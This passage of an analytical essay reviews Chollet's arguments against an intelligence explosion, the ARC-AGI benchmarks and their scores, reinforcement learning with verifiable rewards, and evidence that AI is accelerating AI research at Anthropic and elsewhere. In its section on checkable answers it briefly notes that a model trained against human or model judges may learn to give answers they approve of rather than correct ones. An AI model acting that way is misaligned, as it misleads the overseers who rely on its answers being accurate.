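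- **The source of further gains.** Models might keep improving only as fast as people supply new text and corrections. Or they might improve by trying things, checking the results and training on what worked.
- **Unfamiliar tasks.** A model that has only stored human solutions should fail at easy problems that resemble nothing in its training data.

Chollet had built ARC for the last of these.

### Chollet and Patel, June 2024

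In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a prize of more than $1 million for progress on ARC. They set aside $500,000 for the first team to reach 85%. Chollet explained the purpose to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*.

Chollet described a language model as an "interpolative memory" that stores a huge number of small program templates and solves a problem by finding one that fits and filling in the details. He thought people could also put together a new program on the spot when no stored one fits. His example was the Caesar cipher, a code that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said that models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed with a shift of nine, which is no harder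 for someone who understands the rule.

Patel replied that people also need years of drill to learn mathematics. He accused Chollet of calling a skill "learning" in a child and "memorization" in a model. He also described how Google's model Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a dictionary and a grammar book in its prompt. The language had not been in its training data. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a suitable template from that data.

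This answer is hard to test, because if every success proves that the model already had the right template, no success can count against the theory. Chollet also conceded that models generalize to some degree, because they can't store everything separately and have to compress what they learn into reusable parts. By then the two were arguing about how far models generalize, and whether a larger model of the same kind would generalize further or, as Chollet said, only gain more skill.

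ARC gave him an independent test, and in mid-2024 the scores mentioned in the conversation supported him:

| Test-taker | Score | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI's language model (2020) | 0% | public |
| Claude 3 Opus, a model from the company Anthropic, with worked explanations and a tool for running code | 25% | public |
| Jack Cole's model, with extra training on each puzzle | 35% | private |
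| Jack Cole's model, without that extra training | 1–2% | private |
| Average people, recruited online | about 85% | not stated |

The public puzzles were on the internet, so a large model might have seen the answers during training. Two friends of Patel's had achieved the 25% result in one night, which suggests nobody had yet tried very hard with the biggest models.

Cole's result is the most informative. His model was tiny by the standards of the time, with 240 million adjustable weights, and he first trained it on millions of artificial puzzles in the style of ARC. Then, for each test puzzle, he adjusted its weights again before it answered. Chollet thought this second step made the difference, because an ordinary language model's weights don't change while people use it. The result supports his view that a fixed store of patterns wasn't enough, but it also suggests that the missing ability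 might not be very hard to add. Patel reported that optimistic researchers expected reinforcement learning to add it, in the form of slower, more deliberate thinking. Chollet considered that "the very hard and unobvious part". He expected the solution to combine a search through possible programs with neural networks that suggest where to look.

Chollet said he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of them adapting to tasks that were truly new to them. He was "pretty skeptical" that one would score 80% on ARC within a year. If one did so without training on material meant to anticipate the test, he said, AI would "quite possibly" be on track for general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) notes that reasoning models have since come close to a perfect score on this first version of ARC.

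When Patel asked why some people are more intelligent than others, Chollet answered that the differences are "mostly genetic in nature", and that no amount of training data would turn an unintelligent person into Einstein. He concluded that AI needs a better architecture. This doesn't strictly contradict his 2017 view, which was about what people achieve, not how quickly they learn. But in 2017 he had compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, and now he was saying that AI needed the equivalent of a better brain.

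Patel also asked whether models could replace all remote workers and produce trillions of dollars of output while still only memorizing. Chollet said that memorization can automate almost anything as long as the work doesn't change, and that intelligence becomes necessary when it does. He considered software development to be work that changes. He thought anyone who secretly replaced a programmer with a language model would find out "probably on the first day", and predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years.

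That gives his case against an intelligence explosion a clearer form than it had in 2017. AI research keeps changing, because each advance makes some old methods obsolete. If language models could only reuse templates, they would speed up the routine parts of the work and leave the rest to people, so the feedback would be weak. The argument is sound if the premise is true, but it depends on how much of AI research is really new, and Chollet himself said that even proving a theorem takes a lot of pattern matching. It also applies only to AI that is limited to reusing templates, and he was offering a prize for a better kind.

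### Language models as a cultural technology

The following year, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) gave the fullest statement of the idea that language models are a copy of what civilization knows. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that it is a mistake to see these models as intelligent agents at all, and compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model does something similar with text. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants.

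Farrell and colleagues define an intelligent agent as one that perceives a changing world, builds and revises its own picture of it, and invents new goals. They say that language models do none of this and have no conception of truth or falsity, and that making them larger won't help. They argue that the models also rely on people to rate their answers, give them useful instructions, and discover new things worth passing on.

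This is a good account of where a language model's knowledge comes from, and it strengthens the civilization claim, but it is a much weaker argument against an intelligence explosion. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't one day have the abilities of an agent, since human brains do. They claim that such systems were still very far off in early 2025. By then companies were already training reasoning models with verifiable rewards, which are based on automatic checks such as running software tests. A model can learn from such a check that an answer is right even if nobody has written it down, so it is no longer learning only from human culture.

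An explosion might not need agents of this sort. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, two of the four authors, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But a machine could be good at designing AI without choosing its own goals. People could tell it what to work on, and Good's argument would still apply.

A cultural technology can also bring rapid change. Farrell and colleagues say new printing methods played an important role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They also think large models could speed up science, perhaps by finding connections across fields that no individual could see, or by having several models with different perspectives debate each other. If so, each improvement in the technology could help people make the next one. Chollet said civilization already has this feedback, but we can't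 tell how strong it is just by calling the technology cultural.

James Evans, another of the four, has since moved closer to this position. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the picture of a single giant mind that improves itself "almost certainly wrong". They expect intelligence to grow through societies of people and AIs, and cite findings that reasoning models get more accurate by simulating something like a debate among several voices. Their view keeps Chollet's claim that the important unit is a civilization, but drops his conclusion that an explosion can't happen.

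## Late 2024 to 2026: reasoning models and Chollet's revised view

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Three months earlier, Chollet had told Patel that slower, more deliberate thinking was the hard part. Ordinary language models start answering at once, but o1 first wrote out a long chain of thought, in which it could try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI had trained it to do this through reinforcement learning, as the optimistic researchers Patel mentioned had expected.

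### Learning from answers a computer can check

The training uses problems with verifiable rewards, such as a math question with a known answer or a program that has to pass certain tests. OpenAI hasn't published its exact method. A common version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, goes roughly like this:

1. Start with a large language model, which can already write something resembling a solution.
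2. Give it a problem and let it write several attempts, say 16. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
3. Check the final answers automatically. Attempt *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody grades the reasoning in between.
4. Compare each attempt with the whole group by calculating

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

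5. Adjust the model's weights so that the words in attempts with a positive *A* become more likely, and the words in attempts with a negative *A* become less likely. Then move on to other problems and repeat.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each of those gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, there is nothing to compare, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of four has a 99% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, but one that solves it once in a thousand attempts has less than a 2% chance. This is why the method starts with a model trained on human text, since a network with random weights would write gibberish and almost never succeed.

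So the training can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally, but getting better at easy problems can make it succeed more often at harder ones. Suppose a hard problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate per step to 80%, it will solve the hard one about once in nine attempts, which is often enough to learn from.

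In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training a model, R1-Zero, this way without first showing it any worked solutions chosen for the purpose. Its score on a difficult American high-school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. During training, its chains of thought grew longer and it began to recheck its work. The chains of thought were also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added some human-readable examples when training the version intended for users.

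AlphaGo Zero could learn even from random moves, because every game of Go has a winner, however badly both sides play. It also played against itself, so its opponent improved at the same rate. A reasoning model, by contrast, needs problems that are hard enough to teach it something but easy enough for it to solve sometimes, and somebody has to keep finding or generating harder ones.

Otherwise the resemblance is close. Automatic scoring replaces a human teacher, and the program can discover methods that nobody showed it. Better models also produce more successes to learn from, which is feedback in the loosest sense. But the model, like AlphaGo Zero, can't change its own training procedure.

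In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky had asked why a machine couldn't teach itself to reason as AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go. He was right about a good deal. Models have learned to reason much better by trial and error than by imitation alone, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, that a mathematician produced with Anthropic's model Claude. But so far no machine has learned to reason without first learning from human examples. Reasoning models are more like the original AlphaGo, which began with human games and then went beyond them. They started from human culture, as Chollet would have expected, but it did not limit what they could do.

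The method also works best where answers are easy to check. A computer can test a program in seconds, but it can't determine today whether a new line of research will produce results in two years. Developers can train models on such questions by using people or other models as judges, but those judges can be wrong, and a model may learn to give answers they approve of rather than correct ones.

### o3 and the first ARC test

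On December 20, 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize, the organization behind Chollet and Knoop's contest, announced results for a new reasoning model called o3. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, had scored 5% on the first ARC test that year. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which Chollet wrote, o3 scored far higher on 100 puzzles that were not public:

| Setting | Attempts sampled per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
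|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less computing power | 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| About 172 times more | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The costs for o3 are estimates based on OpenAI's later prices for a similar model. In the more expensive setting, o3 produced about 57 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle, and the extra computing roughly halved its failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. It scored 87.5%, slightly above the roughly 85% that average people recruited online had scored, though Chollet said a smart person would score above 95%.

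He called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and said that everyone would have to update their intuitions about AI. In his view, older models could only fetch a stored program and apply it, while o3 could combine stored pieces into a new program to solve a new problem. OpenAI had not told him how o3 worked, but he guessed that it searched through many possible chains of thought and used another model to evaluate which were promising. He compared this to the way AlphaGo Zero searched through possible moves.

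Chollet saw two weaknesses in such a system. Its "programs" were written in ordinary language, so o3 couldn't run them to see if they worked, and the model judging them might go wrong on unfamiliar problems. He also thought o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labeled, so it couldn't learn the skill by itself as a Go program could. DeepSeek's results a month later make the second objection look much weaker. They show that a model can learn to write useful chains of thought from checks on its final answers alone, though they don't reveal how OpenAI trained o3.

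Six months earlier, Chollet had doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year. He was wrong about the timing, but it is less clear whether o3 met his condition that the model not be trained on material meant to anticipate the test. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. This was legitimate, since the puzzles are meant for training, but it leaves open how much of o3's score came from general ability and how much from practice with puzzles of this kind.

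The test had also turned out to be easier than it looked. Many of the contestants' programs were cheap to run, and a combination of them could solve 81% of the contest's private puzzles, though nobody thought those programs were close to general intelligence. In a January 2025 post, reproduced in the programmer Simon Willison's *10 posts tagged “francois-chollet”*, Chollet wrote that passing the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but "says rather little about how intelligent your system is". This is a fair reading of the evidence, although he had told Patel that a score of 80% without such training might mean much more.

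The cost objection lasted about a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro then scored 90.5% for $11.64 a puzzle, roughly 1/390 of the cost of o3's best run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 93% for $1.88 a puzzle, less than ARC Prize had paid people.

### ARC-AGI-2

On March 24, 2025, ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2, a harder test it had been working on since 2022, according to its *Blog*. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe it as a challenge for reasoning models in particular. The format is the same, but test-takers must combine several ideas in ways they haven't seen. For example, a puzzle might require sorting shapes by size and then coloring each one by its number of holes, two rules that would each be easy to spot alone.

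People could solve every puzzle without training, though on average about three quarters of those who tried a puzzle got it right. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* gives early scores of 0% for large language models such as GPT-4.5 and 1–2% for o3. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score below 30% even with a lot of computing power, so he was right that it could still fail at simple puzzles.

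The gap closed in about 16 months. ARC Prize (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle by December 2025. By then, Poetiq had reached 54% at $30 per puzzle with a system that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and repeatedly refined its answers. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November, the highest score in ARC Prize's *Results*.

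ARC Prize's own contest moved at a similar pace, under much tighter limits on computing. The winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%. All the winning programs are open source and can run without an internet connection. One entry had only 76 million weights, less than a third as many as Jack Cole's 2024 model, and its makers trained it from scratch. It still scored 36% on the public leaderboard, so adapting to new puzzles of this type evidently doesn't require a giant model or training on most of the internet.

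Every ARC puzzle has one correct answer that a computer can check instantly, so the puzzles are ideal for training with verifiable rewards. A lab can generate millions of similar puzzles for its model to practice on. Chollet said in February 2026 that the big labs had directly targeted ARC-AGI-2. The private puzzles still required models to find rules they hadn't seen, which they couldn't do by memorization alone. But success on ARC is much weaker evidence of ability in work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

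### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize announced on March 25, 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. It has to try things, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Test-takers now have to gather the evidence that earlier versions gave them at the start, which is a little closer to how a scientist works.

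The score accounts for how many actions a player uses. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. This is closer to Chollet's 2019 definition than the older tests were, because it measures how much experience a player needs. However, it counts only experience within the game, not what a model saw in training.

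The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. At the start of May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) still put GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 2, and ARC Prize published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Astra was the same model both times, but the software around it, called a harness, was different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other one, the provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit. OpenAI had already found that these two changes tripled the score of its previous model, as it explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3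 benchmark* (2026). Later models show similar gaps:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes news coverage, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8% in the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in less than two months. Scores in the standard harness alone rose from below 1% in early May to 81.2% in November.

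The standard harness is best for comparing companies' models, because it treats them all alike. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. The adapter score is also more relevant to an intelligence explosion, which depends on what a whole system can do, including any software that people or AIs have built around the model.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure, because it thought that even an AI that could win would need to explore much more. Astra took notes on each game in a short code it invented, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. It scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". It could still learn from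 the results of its moves in that setting, so long deliberation before each move may matter less in these games than remembering what has already happened.

In February, before the test's official launch, Chollet had expected models to master it in "about one year", or sooner if labs targeted it, according to a post quoted by a Hacker News commenter. Models took about seven months, though none has yet come close to 100% on the standard harness.

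ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress but doesn't claim it is artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games are small, always respond the same way to the same move, and each have a definite goal. Knoop also said there wasn't enough evidence to call Astra general intelligence. According to the software company Beam AI, Chollet saw genuinely new behavior in Astra's reasoning but noted that the only evidence so far was benchmark scores.

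In December 2024 he had suggested that we will know general intelligence has arrived when people can no longer think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-4, which the organization hopes to launch in early 2027, will test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. That is worth measuring, but ordinary people don't find that easy either. If the next test has to be hard for people as well, AI will have come quite close to meeting his condition.

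### What Chollet has revised

Chollet sees 2024 as the turning point because AI systems started to use what he calls test-time adaptation, changing their own state to suit a new problem while working on it. Reasoning models do this by writing chains of thought, and Cole's model did it by adjusting its weights. Chollet still thinks that making ordinary language models larger was a dead end. His evidence is that GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors, scored only about 10% on the first ARC test. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale training on text had "plateaued on true generalization".

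So Chollet can reasonably say that he was right about the language models of early 2024, which lacked something that making them larger didn't supply. But he had also called the missing part very hard to add, and OpenAI added a good deal of it within six months by training a language model further. He credits o3's success to a new architecture, and Willison wondered whether o3 still counted as a language model. But the text-trained network that Chollet had described as a memory was still at the core of the system, and the optimists' plan for improving it had worked.

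His forecasts have changed even more. In 2017 he didn't expect machines more intelligent than any person until the remote future. In 2026 he forecast human-level AI for around 2030 or the early 2030s. The forecasts concern slightly different levels of ability, but that can't explain such a large change.

He is also trying to build it at his research laboratory, Ndea, with a system that combines the quick pattern recognition of neural networks with a search through precise computer programs. According to The Decoder, the system would keep a library of reusable pieces of program. For each new problem, a neural network would suggest which pieces might help, and a search would put them together. The system would then add any useful new pieces to the library.

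Suppose the library holds 100 pieces and a problem needs six of them in the right order. The system then has 100⁶, or a trillion, combinations to consider. If it has since added ten pieces, and one of them replaces four of the six, the same problem needs only three pieces out of 110, which leaves about 1.3 million combinations. Pieces added while solving earlier problems would therefore make later ones easier to solve. But a library full of rarely useful pieces would slow the search down again, which is one reason Chollet wants a neural network to guide it.

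This is recursive self-improvement in Chollet's loose sense, which covers any feedback at all. It doesn't have to accelerate, and people would still design the learning method. He hopes Ndea's system will speed up science, which fits his claim about civilization but is hard to reconcile with his claim that progress stays linear however much effort goes into it. In May 2024 he wrote that using language models to produce a hundred times more low-quality papers would slow science down, so he presumably thinks the effect depends on whether the AI can invent anything.

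Chollet doesn't retract his conclusion that superhuman AI wouldn't set off an explosion in any of these statements. The closest thing to a new position is a September 2026 post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, where ARC Prize wrote that it was exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement in future tests. ARC Prize didn't say which kind of self-improvement it meant, and wanting to measure self-improvement doesn't imply expecting it to lead to an explosion. Still, in 2017 Chollet treated the question as already settled by the history of science, and his own organization now considers it worth testing.

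However, Chollet's 2024 case for expecting only weak feedback assumed that language models merely reuse templates. He can no longer rely on that premise, because he now says that reasoning models adapt to problems they have never seen. He would have to fall back on his 2017 claims that research is held up by experiments, equipment and coordination rather than by a shortage of intelligence. ARC can't test those claims, because its games respond immediately to every move and cost almost nothing to play.

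## 2025 and 2026: is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies have begun to publish evidence of how much AI helps them, which bears on two claims Chollet made in 2017. He argued that a future AI, like any individual person, could not develop an AI greater than itself, and that the limits of human brains had never slowed AI design much. By the end of 2026, no AI had developed its successor alone, but AI was doing a large share of the work at leading companies and had probably sped up progress at Anthropic considerably.

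### Code as a measure of progress

Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. By May 2026 it was writing more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a publication of the company's Anthropic Institute. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (The introduction gives the same multiple but compares with 2021–2025, so the figure is approximate.)

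Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Now that code takes less effort to write, people also take on jobs that used to be too much trouble. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but it shouldn't be counted as four years of progress, because nobody would have spent that long on it without Claude.

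Writing code is also only one part of research. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to try, waiting for results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the same work takes 60% + 5% = 65% of the time, so the researcher gets about 1.5 times as much done. Instant coding would raise this only to 1.67 times. Somebody also has to check the code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and the company already has Claude review every proposed change.

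Surveys of researchers are a broader but less reliable measure. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, had found little evidential value in an earlier Anthropic survey because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

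METR had good reason to be wary of such surveys. In a trial it ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. Newer models probably do speed programmers up, but the size of the speedup has become harder to measure. When METR (2026) repeated the trial, the new sample lacked many of the tasks on which people expected AI to help most, and probably the keenest AI users as well, so METR concluded that its new estimate of the speedup was likely too low.

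### METR's assessment of Anthropic

It is better to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research by how quickly the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt by outsiders to do this so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

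The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index around a simple model of test scores:

$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function *σ* turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Finding the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks.

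METR compared how fast this index had grown since October 2025 with how fast it grew before then:

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this partly on evidence it couldn't publish. The team was not unanimous, and it said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Anthropic seemed to have progressed as much on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

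The 95% interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Elo ratings and life expectancy have a similar problem, because a trend in either can look straight or curved depending on the scale.

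The problem gets worse as models approach perfect scores. If *α* is 1, an extra unit of capability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%. At high scores, a few badly written questions can therefore greatly change a model's estimated capability. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, meaning that its models already got nearly everything right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that the abilities of public models are also becoming harder to measure as they improve.

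METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first explanation would considerably weaken the case for a doubling.

METR, however, had access to unreleased models' scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including these scores makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate than it was with public models alone. Including them also raised the estimate from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published to about 1.9.

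### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The company's progress might have sped up for reasons other than AI, such as more chips, more staff or a better training method. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause, and the staff had no consensus.

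If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast. If progress has increased only 1.4-fold, the same calculation shows AI making it about 1.3 times as fast. Either speed-up would be important for an AI company, but both are much smaller than the eightfold increase in code.

A new training method could also explain part of the change. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on several measures around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. People developed the method behind those models, so that acceleration is poor evidence that AI was improving itself. Epoch AI also warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR's conclusion has the same limitation, because its benchmarks consist mostly of well-specified tasks.

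Readers can't check METR's estimate of AI's share because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it said the details could help other developers go faster. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote on the company's behalf that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify.

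METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR's analysis went beyond what the company had told the public. Anthropic's public report in August had put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

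METR's report is good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, though how much is uncertain. It is weaker evidence that AI is the main cause, because that claim rests mostly on METR's judgment.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal emoji polls on Slack in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even if the staff were right about their own work, METR's estimate that the pace of progress had only doubled could also be right.

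Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how the two could fit together. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She starts from the fact that models improve both because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so research on methods has to go three times as fast. If methods had contributed two thirds of progress to begin with, that research would have to go 2.5 times as fast.

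Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes, as a rough guide, that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally:

$$\text{progress on methods} \propto L^{1/2}E^{1/2}$$

Here *L* is the amount of research labor and *E* is the computing power for experiments. If *E* keeps growing at the same rate as before, tripling progress requires nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the initial requirement at roughly 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

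This is close to what the staff reported, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. If labor had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and computing power had 0.3, tripling progress would require only about 5 times as much labor. With those exponents reversed, it would require about 39 times as much. Nobody knows the exponents well, and METR's own trial had shown that people can misjudge even whether AI makes them faster or slower.

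Cotra's argument does show that a very large gain for individual researchers can turn into a much smaller gain for the whole company. Chollet was right to expect this kind of friction. But he also thought that a shortage of human brainpower had hardly slowed AI design. If AI has doubled the rate of progress mainly by supplying more skilled labor, he must have been wrong about that. One researcher told METR that setting up a single experiment could once take a day or two of work, so some were never run, and that people now tried far more ideas with AI's help. The computers to run the experiments already existed, but researchers hadn't had enough time to set the experiments up.

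### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress. AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, as at Anthropic, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and greater investment in the organization.

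The two companies' figures on code don't conflict, since a person can direct a change without writing any of it. Their rates of progress are harder to reconcile. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in its research. METR considered it possible that Anthropic had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. The companies' indexes may also be too different to compare.

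AI could be contributing even though the trend is steady. Bloom and colleagues found that in other industries, keeping a technology improving at the same rate takes more and more research. AI might be supplying some of that extra research at DeepMind, in which case progress would have slowed without it. But DeepMind's experience shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without moving noticeably faster, so Anthropic's figures on code can't establish a speed-up by themselves.

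In an interview that The News International reported on in November 2026, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He meant that AI was helping to build its successors, which is feedback in the loose sense and requires neither acceleration nor full autonomy. AI could have been important to the latest models while the overall trend stayed steady. He might also have been thinking of work done after the October report. The report is still better evidence of how fast DeepMind was progressing, because his remarks were not a measurement.

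### Choosing the right experiments

Anthropic says that in both the engineering and the research parts of AI development, Claude is much better at reaching a goal than at choosing one. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. The speedup can be measured automatically, so this is the kind of work that reasoning models can most easily practice.

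A more ambitious test came from AI safety research, and asked whether a weak model can train a stronger one without holding it back. Researchers score a method by how much of the gap it closes between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model trained on correct answers scores 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has closed half the gap.

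Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents went well beyond writing code: they proposed ideas, designed and ran their own experiments, and shared their findings with one another. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the method was less useful than its score suggested because the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

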